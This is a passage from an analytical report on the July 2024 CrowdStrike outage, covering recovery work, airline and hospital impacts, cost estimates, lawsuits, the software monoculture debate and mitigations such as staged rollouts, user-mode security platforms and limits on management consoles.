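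Some organisations suffered because a supplier's computers had crashed. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that several of the largest US laboratory companies had delays or could not process results. A hospital whose own computers worked might therefore still have waited for blood test results.

### Repairing one machine

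For computers that kept crashing after a restart, CrowdStrike's fix was to start the machine in safe mode and delete the faulty file, as GeekWire reported. On an office laptop, the repair went roughly like this:

1. A technician went to the laptop, because it crashed too soon for her to repair it over the network. (Many servers have a separate remote console that works even when Windows doesn't.)
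2. She interrupted the normal startup. If the disk was encrypted, the laptop usually asked for a recovery key. With BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, this key has 48 digits.
3. She started the laptop in safe mode, which left out Falcon's driver.
4. She deleted the one faulty file and restarted the laptop normally.

Companies often keep recovery keys on a central server. If that server had also crashed, they might have had to repair it first. TechTarget reported a possible workaround for BitLocker the following week.

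Deleting a file takes seconds, but reaching the machine and starting it in the right mode takes much longer. At 15 minutes per laptop, the hypothetical company with 10,000 laptops would need 2,500 hours of work. A team of 20 technicians would take about 16 working days, even if every laptop was in the building and every key was available. For employees at home, a technician might have to read out the key and the instructions over the phone.

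The company's RMM software would be little help, because its client program runs only after Windows has started. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* noted that technicians had to apply the fix to each computer by hand unless they could automate it. Microsoft published scripts for this and assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers.

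Recovery was easier to automate in the cloud, where an engineer can attach a crashed machine's disk to a working machine and run a script. Parametrix's report *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* found that industries relying on physical computers took longer to recover.

By 24 July, five days after the outage, about 97% of the affected devices were working again, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*. If Microsoft's estimate of the total is right, about 255,000 machines were still down. CrowdStrike's root cause analysis reports that by 29 July the number of its Windows client programs online was back to about 99% of the level before the update. That figure includes machines that never crashed, so it doesn't show precisely how many still needed repair.

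### Why Delta took longer than United

After an airline repairs its computers, its crews and aircraft can still be in the wrong cities. Delta Air Lines had by far the most trouble with this. Delta's figures in the table come from AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). United's figures come from its lawsuit against an insurer, described in Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

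| | Delta | United |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled flights | About 7,000 in five days | More than 1,600 |
| Affected passengers | More than 1 million | More than 200,000 |
| Airline's own figure for its loss | More than $500 million | $113.7 million |

*Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered* (Romero, 2026) describes a court filing in which the insurer, Homesite, says United was fully back online by the morning of 22 July and cancelled only one flight that day. A short outage would benefit Homesite, which disputes some of United's later losses, but United's much lower number of cancellations fits this account.

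Delta had to reset 40,000 servers manually, according to ITPro. If each reset took 15 minutes, the work would take 10,000 hours, or just over four days for 200 technicians on 12-hour shifts. Delta said during the outage that its crew-scheduling system needed the most time and manual work. Every cancelled flight changed where crews and aircraft were, so the longer the system was down, the more changes it had to process.

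Delta and CrowdStrike blame each other. Delta said CrowdStrike "cut corners, took shortcuts" and failed to test the update, according to ABC News' *Delta sues cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike over tech outage that canceled flights*. CrowdStrike and Microsoft both say Delta turned down their offers of help, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*.

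Delta's complaint about testing is largely fair, because CrowdStrike never ran the new rules in a real client program before releasing them. But United received the same file and recovered sooner, so Delta's own systems and response, not poor testing, must explain why it needed five days. Outside help might not have shortened the work on crew schedules by much, though.

The US Department of Transportation investigated how Delta treated its passengers and closed the case in 2026 after finding that passengers received prompt refunds and adequate help. Its findings don't explain why the recovery was slow.

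### Disruptions at 759 hospitals

The best measurements of the outage come from Tully and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, San Diego. They already had a system that scanned hospital networks over the internet for signs of ransomware attacks at hospitals that use Epic, a common electronic health records system.

Every three hours, the system counted how many of each hospital's public internet addresses responded. The researchers recorded a disruption when the count differed from its average over the previous two weeks by at least two standard deviations. Every two and a half hours, the system also tried to contact the servers through which other software requests patient records from Epic.

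The researchers found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%) on 19 July. They identified 460 through address scans alone, 206 through record servers alone, and 93 through both.

The record servers provide stronger evidence of a link to CrowdStrike than the address scans do. The researchers counted 128 outages on these servers that day, compared with averages of 6 a day in the two weeks before and 10.5 a day in the two weeks after. They give no comparison like this for the address scans, and some hospitals would probably cross the two-standard-deviation limit on any ordinary day. They also do not report checking whether each hospital used Falcon, so some of the 759 disruptions may have had other causes. But the scans could miss failures in cloud services and behind firewalls, and they covered few hospitals without Epic.

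Most hospitals recovered much faster than Delta. The median outage for organisations whose record servers failed was 5.1 hours. Of the disruptions the address scans found, 58% ended within six hours and 8% lasted more than 48 hours.

Four researchers then examined 1,098 affected services to work out what each one did. They judged that 239 directly concerned patient care, including services for viewing scans, reading patients' records and monitoring unborn babies. Another 631 were either irrelevant to patients, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify.

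The study did not measure harm to patients. Hospitals have paper procedures for such failures, and the researchers could not tell whether staff at a particular hospital had kept working without the affected systems. They cite evidence that these procedures increase the risk of errors, but nobody has counted the errors made that day.

### The $5.4 billion estimate

The most widely quoted estimate of the cost, $5.4 billion, comes from Parametrix's press release *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (24 July 2024). Parametrix produced the figure with a model and published it while some CrowdStrike customers were still recovering. It covers the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft, so it leaves out smaller businesses, most foreign companies and the time that stranded passengers lost.

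Parametrix estimated the average loss at $44 million per affected company, ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Outage Losses Estimated at a Staggering $5.4B* gives Parametrix's totals for the worst-affected industries: $1.94 billion for healthcare, $1.15 billion for banking and $0.86 billion for airlines.

The airline total of $0.86 billion is at least plausible, even if Delta had a reason to claim a high figure, because Delta and United alone claim losses of more than $610 million between them. The total implies an average of $143 million for each of six airlines, but this is a poor guide to any one company's loss, since Delta's claimed loss is more than four times United's.

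No similar check is available for healthcare, the largest item. Parametrix sells insurance for such events, so it benefits when companies worry about them, but the total is probably the right order of magnitude.

### Who paid

Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion loss. Large companies usually have high deductibles, and many had policy limits far below what such an outage could cost.

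United was better insured than most. It bore the first $50 million of its losses, and its insurers had agreed to cover up to $200 million above that. According to its complaint, seven insurers paid their full limits and only Homesite refused to pay its $5 million share.

United and Homesite sued each other in July 2026, two years after the outage. The dispute is partly about $20.4 million that United spent on hotels, meals, travel credits and other compensation for passengers. United says the law required these payments, while Homesite says United has not identified any such law. Homesite's insurance appears to cover only losses above $95 million. Without the compensation, United's loss would be about $93 million, so Homesite would owe nothing. Homesite also alleges that United has recovered some of its losses from third parties.

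A customer can also try to recover its losses from the supplier, but Ilia Kolochenko, a security executive and lawyer, told Security Management that most security suppliers' contracts exclude or cap such damages. CrowdStrike's lawyer said its liability to Delta should be under $10 million, according to Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). That is less than 2% of what Delta says it lost.

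Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, and CrowdStrike filed its own suit in federal court the same day. In May 2025 the state judge dismissed part of Delta's fraud claim and, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, was sceptical of Delta's attempts to get around the contract's limits on damages. But KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* reported that she allowed Delta to try to prove gross negligence. Courts often refuse to enforce limits on damages when the supplier was grossly negligent.

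*Commitments and Contingencies*, the legal note in CrowdStrike's March 2026 annual report, states that the two sides were still gathering evidence from each other. The case was still pending in June.

Other plaintiffs have done worse. In June 2025, a federal judge dismissed a suit by airline passengers because the federal airline deregulation law overrode their claims. An appeals panel also rejected their case, and in September 2026 one passenger asked the Supreme Court to hear it (Curley, 2026, *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*). In January 2026, the judge who dismissed the passengers' suit also dismissed one by CrowdStrike's shareholders, who did not appeal.

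CrowdStrike recorded expenses of $177.8 million for the outage and related matters over the two financial years to January 2026, after subtracting expected insurance payments. This is about 3% of Parametrix's estimate of the Fortune 500's losses. It does not include the extra products and better terms that CrowdStrike offered to keep customers. CrowdStrike describes its settlement offers to customers as "immaterial" and says its insurance will cover them entirely.

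Investors punished CrowdStrike far more severely at first. Its share price fell 32% in 11 days, removing $25 billion of its market value, according to Newsmax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). The fall gave its managers a strong reason to prevent another outage, but it did not compensate any customer. The damage to sales did not last either. Revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was 28% higher than a year earlier (TNOnline's *CrowdStrike reverte prejuízo, supera projeções e anuncia acordo para aquisição de empresa*).

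Removing the caps would give suppliers a stronger reason to test their updates, but it would not guarantee that customers got their money back. CrowdStrike expected revenue of about $6.1 billion for the financial year to January 2027. Paying the Fortune 500's estimated losses would have taken almost all of that, before any payment to the thousands of other customers whose computers also crashed.

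## When one shared defender is worth its risk

CrowdStrike's sales kept growing after the outage, and the customers who stayed may have been right to do so. If a company replaces a widely used security product, the new one may stop fewer attacks. The additional break-ins would happen one at a time and rarely make the news, but over the years the losses from them could exceed those from an occasional shared failure.

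### The fear of software monoculture

Security specialists were debating this trade-off long before the CrowdStrike outage. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity*, a report for a computer industry trade association, that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk. They reasoned that one attack on a flaw in Windows can work on every computer that runs it, just as one disease can destroy a whole field planted with a single variety (a monoculture).

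According to the technology blog Freedom to Tinker (2004), a common product is a more attractive target, and an infection spreads faster because the next computer it reaches probably runs the same product. The blog called this extra risk the "monoculture penalty".

Bruce Schneier, who wrote the report with six others, later qualified its argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He still thought monocultures dangerous but pointed out three flaws in the reasoning. Computers with the same software still differ in their firewalls, settings and installed fixes, which helps explain why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Running several products also takes more money and expertise. And two or three suppliers provide very little variety compared with the hundreds of potato varieties that traditionally protected South American farmers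 from blight.

Firewalls and settings are less reassuring for security and management products, because these products' client programs fetch updates and commands from behind the firewall. CrowdStrike's faulty rule reached customers with many kinds of networks.

### Why identical computers can be safer

In 2007 the US Air Force planned to buy only desktop computers with virtually the same software, and it asked for advice on the security risks. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, held a workshop with 18 speakers. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reported the findings, which distinguish three kinds of attack:

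| Kind of attack | What it exploits | Effect of making all computers alike |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration attack | A mistake in how someone set up the computer | Helps, because experts can prepare one setup with great care |
| Technology attack | A programming or design error in the software | Hurts, because every computer has the same error |
| Trust attack | One computer's misplaced trust in another | Helps somewhat, because a varied network offers the intruder more kinds of flaw through which to get in |

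The workshop report advised the Air Force to go ahead because the participants believed configuration mistakes were the most common weakness, though they had no data to confirm this. The report also predicted that attackers would turn to technology and trust attacks once the easy mistakes were gone.

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, concluded that a monoculture is a sensible defence if it comes with automated diversity, which makes small random changes to each copy of a program without changing what the program does. Windows Vista, for example, placed parts of the operating system at different memory addresses on different computers. An attack that relied on a particular address would usually crash the program instead of taking control of it. This protection does not always work, and a crash is still a serious problem on a computer that has to keep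 running.

Automated diversity would not have helped against the SolarWinds, Kaseya or Stryker attacks or the CrowdStrike outage, because none of them depended on a program being at a particular address in memory.

The Kaseya and Stryker attacks are closer to what the workshop called trust attacks, and Schneider's report offered no ready-made defence against those. It recommended redesigning networks so that computers trust each other less. It also warned that when software runs many servers on one physical machine, an intruder who controls that software controls all the servers. A management console is a similarly valuable target.

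### Losses inside one company and across many

Insurers have studied shared failure because it threatens their business. An insurer can cover house fires because only a few of its customers have one in any year. If all the houses burned down on the same night, the premiums would not be enough to pay the claims.

*Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) distinguishes two kinds of correlation, or tendency for computer failures to happen together. Internal correlation is between computers within one company, and global correlation is between different companies with the same insurer. A dishonest employee may damage many of his employer's computers but rarely affects other companies, so internal correlation is high and global correlation is low, while a worm can make both high.

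The wipe at Stryker had high internal correlation but almost no global correlation, because the console managed only one company's devices. In the CrowdStrike outage, both were high. In a companion paper, *On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (2006), Böhme and Kataria explain that internal correlation affects whether a company wants insurance, while global correlation affects what the insurer has to charge. A company choosing a security product has good reason to consider internal correlation but little reason to consider global correlation, since most of the losses from companies failing together fall on others.

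### An invented example with 1,000 organisations

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose that 1,000 organisations each have an independent 5% chance of a serious breach every year. A shared defender would reduce each organisation's chance to 1%, but add a 0.3% yearly chance that all 1,000 fail together.

The expected number of victims per year is:

- **With separate defences:** 1,000 × 0.05 = 50
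- **With the shared defender:** 0.997 × 10 + 0.003 × 1,000 = 12.97, or about 13

On this measure the shared defender is clearly better. But the total cost may grow faster than the number of victims. Suppose that it grows with the square of that number, so one victim costs 1 unit, 10 cost 100 and 1,000 cost 1,000,000. The expected cost is then the average of the squares, which equals the square of the average plus the variance, a measure of how much the number of victims varies from year to year. The variance is 47.5 with separate defences (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) and 9.9 in an ordinary year with the shared defender (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99). The expected cost per year is:

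- **With separate defences:** 50² + 47.5 = 2,547.5, or about 2,548 units
- **With the shared defender:** 0.997 × (10² + 9.9) + 0.003 × 1,000² ≈ 109.6 + 3,000, or about 3,110 units

Now the shared defender is worse, even though it prevents about three-quarters of the breaches. Nearly all its expected loss comes from a disaster that happens once in 333 years on average.

Whether one shared defender is worth its risk depends on how much worse a breach is for each victim when many others have one at the same time. It is probably somewhat worse, because technicians are scarce when everyone needs them, as they were after the CrowdStrike outage, and patients can't go to another hospital if its computers are down too. A working paper, *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management*, found that uniform software raises a company's expected loss, so software diversity can be worthwhile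 even for a company that doesn't mind taking risks. *Correlated failures, diversification and information security risk* (2011) also includes the cost of diversity and shows when it is worthwhile.

However, the square is a strong assumption, because it makes each victim's loss 20 times as large when 1,000 organisations fail together as when 50 do. That seems too high for an outage like CrowdStrike's, in which the typical hospital record server was back within hours. It is more plausible for an attack that destroys data at organisations that all depend on the same few specialists to restore it.

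Even with the square, small changes to the example reverse the result:

| Version of the example | Expected yearly cost, in units |
|---|---|
| Separate defences | 2,548 |
| Shared defender, as described | 3,110 |
| Shared defender with a 0.2% chance of common failure | 2,110 |
| Shared defender whose common failure hits half of the organisations | 860 |
| Two equally good defenders with 500 organisations each, failing independently | 1,644 |

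The shared defender breaks even when the yearly chance of common failure is about 0.24%. Nobody can tell 0.24% from 0.3% using a supplier's record, because at either rate centuries would normally pass without such a failure. If cost rises in proportion to the number of victims, the break-even chance is about 4%, or once in 25 years, which leaves much more room for error.

The share of customers hit by a common failure matters as much as the chance of one. If that chance is 0.3%, the shared defender is worse than separate defences only if the failure reaches over 90% of customers. The attacks through SolarWinds and Kaseya harmed far smaller shares, but that is weak evidence about how far the next attack will reach.

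The example also leaves out Freedom to Tinker's point about attractive targets. A defender used by 1,000 organisations is a more attractive target than one used by ten, so the chance of a common failure may rise as more organisations join.

The choice is easier for a single organisation. Joining cuts its own chance of a breach from 5% to about 1.3%, even counting common failures, so joining makes sense even if the group's expected loss rises. A regulator or an insurer would have to consider the loss across the whole group.

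### What organisations gain from a shared defender

A supplier with thousands of customers can learn from an attack on one of them and protect the rest the same day with new detection content. It can also employ specialists whom few customers could afford, such as the FireEye investigators who found the Orion backdoor.

Small organisations gain the most from a shared defender. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes at least five full-time employees, more than a dental practice can hire. Many companies therefore buy managed detection and response (MDR), a service in which outside analysts monitor the customer's EDR software and respond to attacks.

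Small companies also need the help more than they may think. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026*, which analyses the cyber insurer's claims, found that ransomware claims from companies with less than $25 million in revenue became 21% more frequent in 2025, and their average cost rose 40%, to $422,000. The attackers mostly scanned the internet for vulnerable equipment and attacked whoever owned it, rather than looking for small companies.

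Another reason to let a provider protect many companies is that a company tends to spend too little on its own security. A break-in there can help intruders get into its business partners, but the company doesn't pay for their losses. Zhao, Xue and Whinston (2013), in *Managing Interdependent Information Security Risks*, concluded that insurance doesn't solve this problem, and examined managed security services as an alternative. A provider responsible for several connected companies has more reason to consider how a breach at one affects the others.

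The best figure for EDR's effect comes from the insurance broker Marsh. It compared thousands of organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with claims data, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025). Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each 25% increase in EDR deployment on laptops and workstations was associated with a further 10% reduction in the likelihood of a breach. If each reduction applied to the remaining risk, going from no EDR to full coverage would cut the likelihood by about a third.

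That is much less than the 80% reduction in the invented example. With a reduction of one-third, the 1,000 organisations would have about 36 expected victims a year, still fewer than 50. The true effect of EDR may be smaller, because organisations that install it everywhere probably take more care in other ways.

The ransomware group Akira was behind more than 40% of the insurer At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025, and 60% of Akira's victims had a leading EDR product. The only victims to avoid full encryption had such a product and an MDR service monitoring it around the clock. At-Bay sells MDR, so it benefits from this finding. The comparison also covers only companies that Akira managed to attack, so it leaves out any attacks that EDR stopped earlier. Still, it is good evidence that EDR is often not enough without someone monitoring it.

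These figures support having good protection more than having the same protection as everyone else. Marsh measured how much EDR each organisation had, and a company could presumably get much of the benefit from any competent supplier. Pooled detection improves as a supplier gains customers, but a supplier with a few thousand may already see most new attacks early.

### Companies are cutting their number of suppliers

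Help Net Security's *Your security stack looks fine from the dashboard and that's the problem* cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 62% of organisations were reducing their number of security vendors and 36% planned to continue over the next three years. A company that uses fewer security products has fewer connections between them to maintain.

A company that goes from 30 suppliers to 10 may well become safer. But if most other companies choose the same 10, companies worldwide become more likely to fail together, and no individual company would notice the increased risk.

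The market is already concentrated by one count. Resilient Cyber's *Systemic Concentrated Cyber Risks* cites a finding that 150 companies provide 90% of the technology products and services that attackers could target worldwide, and that 15 provide 62%. These figures cover all kinds of technology, but a product with kernel access to every laptop is far more dangerous to share than a video player. A useful measure would therefore weight each product by how much access it has as well as how widely it is used.

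No measure of IT concentration is in general use. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Risks associated with IT monoculture needs further examination* notes that there is no agreed threshold for an IT monoculture and that people mostly rely on recognising one when they see it. A regulator who wanted to limit concentration would first have to decide how to measure it.

### What a second supplier costs

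A company that uses two security products instead of one needs its staff to learn two consoles, manage two sets of administrator accounts and check two streams of updates. Schneier thought a single system set up by experts was far more secure than two set up by people with less expertise.

Many companies struggle to keep even one security product working. The same Help Net Security article reports that endpoint protection and EDR were out of compliance on 23% of the devices studied by Absolute Security. Absolute sells software that keeps such products running, so the figure may be high, but it comes from tens of millions of company computers. A second product would give these companies more software to keep up to date.

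More products can also give intruders more ways in. If a company has two management products, each with an independent 1% yearly chance of letting an intruder in, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. If either product can reach the whole network, adding the second has almost doubled the risk that an intruder gains that reach. The second product limits the damage only if each controls a separate part of the network, so that losing one leaves the rest working.

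These drawbacks mostly apply to diversity within one company. When two unrelated companies choose different suppliers, each still maintains one product and gives attackers no extra way in. A second supplier helps a great deal against shared failure across organisations. In the invented example, it nearly halved the expected cost, from 3,110 to 1,644 units. Schneier's remark that two is little better than one in a monoculture was about how infections spread.

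That result assumes both suppliers are equally good and fail independently. A market split among many small suppliers might include some that test their updates badly or can't afford good engineers. Two products may also share a third-party component, just as two AI defenders may run on the same model, so one flaw could affect both.

### Flaws in the security products themselves

Security software has to examine untrusted files, so an error in the code that opens them can let an attacker in. In *How to Compromise the Enterprise Endpoint* (June 2016), Tavis Ormandy of Google's Project Zero described several critical flaws he had found in the scanning engine shared by Symantec's business products and its Norton antivirus software. An attacker could exploit some of them by emailing someone a file, because the scanner would open it automatically even if the recipient never did.

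Customers had installed Symantec's product to protect themselves from malicious files, but its flaws created a new way for such files to compromise their computers. On Windows, some of the faulty code ran in the kernel, so a successful attacker could gain control of the whole computer. Ormandy also found that Symantec was using open-source code that it had not updated for at least seven years.

Security equipment at the edge of a network can have the same effect. SonicWall makes firewalls and devices for virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted connections that let employees reach the office network from outside. In 2025 Akira attacked companies that used SonicWall devices on a large scale, and At-Bay traced one in three of its ransomware claims that year to the devices. The attackers got in through the device each time, though some of these break-ins may have relied on stolen passwords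 or poor settings rather than programming errors.

The attacks also produced the global correlation that worries insurers. Unrelated companies made similar claims within a few months because they had bought the same equipment. The frequency of At-Bay's ransomware claims rose 53% in the second half of 2025, but the total for the year was only slightly higher than for 2024, so this shared failure was far smaller than the one in the invented example.

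A company could have avoided these attacks by removing its SonicWall device, but its employees would still have needed a way to work from home. Another supplier's VPN might have had flaws too. In 2025, attackers got in through VPNs of all makes in 73% of the ransomware attacks in At-Bay's data with a known entry point, up from 38% two years earlier.

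## Ways to limit the damage, tested against the cases

An organisation that keeps using shared security software can still limit how many machines one failure reaches and how long they stay down. Some measures are up to the supplier and others to the customer. Most make daily work a little slower or less convenient to guard against a failure that may never happen.

### Staged rollout

After the 2024 outage, CrowdStrike began releasing its detection content in stages. A new rule that passes a small initial test goes to successively larger groups of machines, called rings. After each step, CrowdStrike waits and collects data from the machines. It withdraws the rule if they crash, slow down or raise many false alarms.

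If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty rule to 1% of the machines in July 2024, the rule would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million, provided that the company noticed the problem before sending it to the rest. It very likely would have noticed, because at the pace the file actually spread, more than 1,000 computers in the first group would have crashed every minute. However, a computer stuck in a boot loop can't report its own crash, so the supplier has to treat a sudden loss of contact with computers as a warning that they may have crashed.

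Rarer faults are harder to catch. Suppose a fault affects one machine in 10,000, perhaps because only those machines have a certain network card. A first group of 1,000 machines would have less than a 10% chance of including one. A group of 85,000 would include eight or nine on average, but that many crashes might not stand out from the number on an ordinary day.

The first group also has to resemble the others. A supplier that tries updates only on its own office laptops won't find a fault that affects old hospital servers. WatchGuard's *Microsoft AMDR* describes the stages that the security supplier uses to deal with this. Updates go through internal tests, then a controlled trial with pilot customers, and then a "Friends & Family" channel made up of WatchGuard's own computers and a small number of customers. WatchGuard can pause a rollout if data from customers' machines shows that its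 software is failing to load. The company wrote the document to show that it follows Microsoft's rules, so the document is better evidence of the procedure than of how well it works.

Staged rollout does little against a hidden backdoor. SUNBURST, the backdoor in SolarWinds Orion, stayed inactive for 12 to 14 days, so it would have passed a one-day observation period. A three-week period might also have missed it, because on most servers the backdoor did little more than look up a domain name, which crash counts would not reveal. The longer wait would also have delayed every genuine security fix.

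### How long to wait

If a new detection rule covers an attack that is already under way, machines outside the first group remain unprotected until their turn comes. Let *a* be the daily chance that the attack hits an unprotected machine, and let *d* be the delay in days. The delay adds about *a* × *d* to the machine's chance of infection. Let *q* be the chance that the update has a fault that would crash the machine and that the first group would reveal. The delay pays when

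*a* × *d* < *q*

CrowdStrike's 10 to 12 content updates a day come to about 4,000 a year. If one in 10,000 had a fault like the one in July 2024, there would be an outage about every two and a half years. That rate is an assumption, but it gives a sense of scale:

| Delay | Daily chance of attack at which the delay stops paying | Equivalent for 10,000 laptops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.24% | 24 laptops a day |
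| 1 day | 0.01% | 1 laptop a day |
| 14 days | 0.0007% | 1 laptop every two weeks |

An hour's delay is therefore almost always worthwhile. Only something like a fast-spreading worm would hit 24 of the company's laptops in a day, and an hour is long enough to notice a fault that crashes computers within minutes. A two-week delay is much harder to justify.

The formula gives a crash and an infection equal weight. If an infection does 20 times as much harm, perhaps because the intruder can then steal the company's data, the balance for a one-hour delay falls to 0.012% a day, or just over one laptop. An argument for waiting longer is that a faulty update crashes everyone's machines at once, making technicians scarce.

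Kaseya's delay in releasing its fix for the credentials flaw in VSA was not worthwhile. The attackers struck before the fix reached customers who ran their own servers, and the number of MSPs they compromised was at most 3% of the number DIVD had found. So *a* × *d* was up to about 3%, and the delay would have been worthwhile only if the fix had more than a 3% chance of disabling every customer's server. Kaseya could not have known the date of the attack, but it had known about the flaw since April.

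The right delay depends on the update. Microsoft fixed 1,093 flaws in Windows and other products in November 2026, according to a count in *Outlookのゼロデイ修正に注意* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT. It was the third month in a row with roughly 1,000, reportedly because Microsoft now uses AI to find flaws. Attackers may never use most of them, but they were already exploiting one in Outlook. A supplier can send out a fix for a flaw that is already being exploited within hours and take longer over the others.

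### Customers' control over updates

CrowdStrike's customers can now choose where and when new rules arrive. The hypothetical company with 10,000 laptops could accept new rules on its office laptops immediately and on its payroll server a few hours later. That would spare the payroll server most faulty rules, but it would also delay new protection for a server that attackers know is important.

A dental practice has nobody to make such decisions and will probably keep the supplier's default settings. Too much control can also be harmful. SlashGear's *7 Ways Microsoft Is Finally Fixing Windows 11 In 2026* (2026) reports that people can now pause Windows updates for up to 35 days at a time and renew the pause indefinitely. Someone who keeps renewing it gets no security fixes.

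Waiting also helps only if other customers install the new rules first. If every customer held new rules back for a day, a faulty rule would crash all their machines a day later. The supplier has to choose which group gets the rules first, and it can do this for customers who never change the settings.

### Microsoft's rules for security suppliers

Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) says that members of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, the company's programme for security suppliers, must release updates gradually, in rings, and monitor the results. They must also test their incident response. Microsoft's *Preparing for what’s next* (2025) adds that since 1 April 2025 suppliers have had to meet the programme's new requirements to keep their signing rights for antivirus drivers on Windows.

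That is a serious penalty because a supplier needs those rights to release a new kernel driver. David Weston, the Microsoft vice president responsible for Windows security, said in CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*, "If you can't meet the resiliency requirements, you can't be a partner."

The rules would probably have prevented most of the crashes in 2024 if CrowdStrike had applied them to its detection content. The company already released its code in stages, so a rule that covered only code would have changed nothing. Total Defense, a smaller antivirus supplier, says that its phased releases also cover the signatures its product uses to recognise malware. Outsiders can't easily check such statements, because members of the programme sign a nondisclosure agreement with Microsoft and the published evidence comes mostly from the suppliers.

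### Moving security software out of the kernel

The Windows Resiliency Initiative, which Microsoft announced in November 2024, also aims to let security products work without their own kernel drivers. On 17 November 2026 Microsoft released the result, the Windows endpoint security platform, for general use on Windows 11.

According to Microsoft's *What's next*, a security product on the platform runs in user mode and tells Windows which events to monitor. Windows monitors them in the kernel, notifies the product and can block an event at the product's request. The first release covers files, processes, the registry (the database in which Windows keeps its settings) and the Object Manager, which keeps track of resources such as open files. Windows has recovery mechanisms to restore the system if a product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup.

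With this design, the July 2024 rule would have crashed Falcon but left Windows running. Falcon might have crashed again each time it restarted and read the rule, leaving the laptop unprotected for a while. But the laptop would have stayed connected to the network and could have received the corrected file without a technician. ilSoftware's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* points out that a security program in user mode can still freeze, slow the computer down or apply a wrong rule. A rule that blocked a program a hospital needed would do the same harm in either mode.

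Suppliers had three main objections to leaving the kernel:

- **Visibility.** The platform answers Pavel Yosifovich's warning that user-mode software learns of new processes too late, at least for the events it covers, because the product can ask Windows to block them. Network traffic is not among the areas Microsoft lists, although heavy traffic analysis was one of its own examples of work that drivers do faster.
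- **Speed.** To block a process before it does anything, Windows presumably has to hold it until the product replies, and each reply takes time. Tony Anscombe of ESET told CIO Dive that customers who notice a slowdown may start turning protection off.
- **Tampering.** Anscombe also said that ransomware groups already use "EDR killers", tools that disable security software. Windows can run antivirus programs as protected processes, which other programs can't easily stop, and WatchGuard uses this feature. An intruder who gets code into the kernel through another company's weak driver may still be able to stop them.

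The suppliers' plans suggest that these objections still matter. Bitdefender and Sophos expected to release their first products for the platform by the end of 2026. CrowdStrike planned to follow in the first quarter of 2027, when Microsoft's Defender was also due, but only as a preview. Alex Ionescu of CrowdStrike said that the platform would "augment the kernel-level protection Falcon customers already count on", so Falcon will apparently keep its driver. Microsoft has not banned such drivers and says it will continue to support them. The release is for Windows 11, which runs on PCs, but crashed servers caused much of the harm in 2024.

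Microsoft's initiative will make competing security products depend on the same Windows component to detect attacks. If that component has a flaw, a company that carefully chose a different supplier from its neighbours may fail along with them. This is a better objection than the doubts some critics have raised about Microsoft's motives. A commentator named Roth, quoted in BornCity's *Microsoft blocks virus scanners from kernel access*, called the initiative strategic positioning and argued that CrowdStrike's design was an outlier. Microsoft does compete with the suppliers whose access it controls, but Roth understates the problem, since many security products have kernel drivers and any of them could contain a serious mistake.

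For drivers that stay in the kernel, Microsoft plans stricter certification tests and ways to isolate a faulty driver. HotHardware's *Microsoft Launches Windows Driver Quality Initiative to Reduce BSOD Crashes* reports that Microsoft will also be able to use the cloud to return a faulty driver to an earlier version. A rollback might not have helped in 2024. CrowdStrike's driver had contained the error since February, so the previous version could have crashed on the same rule.

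### Limiting what a console can do

Neither staged updates nor user-mode software would have protected Stryker, because its devices executed valid commands. On 18 March 2026, a week after the attack, CISA (2026) issued an alert about management consoles.

CISA's first recommendation is to use narrower roles. In Intune, a role defines which actions an administrator may take and which users and devices they apply to. The hypothetical company could let each help-desk employee wipe laptops only at her own office. If her office has 300 laptops, someone who steals her account can erase at most 300 of the 10,000. The company has to update roles as people change jobs, and sometimes the only person on duty will lack the right permission.

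Narrow roles would have helped at Stryker only if the attackers' first account had lacked the power to create a Global Administrator. Some account must have that power, so CISA also recommends logins that resist phishing, such as the public-key logins that would have protected RSA's customers. Nobody has explained publicly how the attackers got into the first account, so it is unclear whether such logins would have stopped them. Stryker and Microsoft both contributed to CISA's alert, but it does not specify which of these measures Stryker lacked.

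CISA's third recommendation is to have a second administrator approve wipes and other sensitive changes. This might have stopped the attack, unless the intruders could use their new account to create their own approver.

An hourly limit on device wipes would also help. At 50 an hour, the attackers could have erased 150 devices in three hours instead of almost 80,000. The limit would have to be one that a Global Administrator could not raise. For example, the supplier could raise it only after a day's wait and a warning to several people at the company. Few companies need to erase thousands of devices in one night, so the inconvenience would be small.

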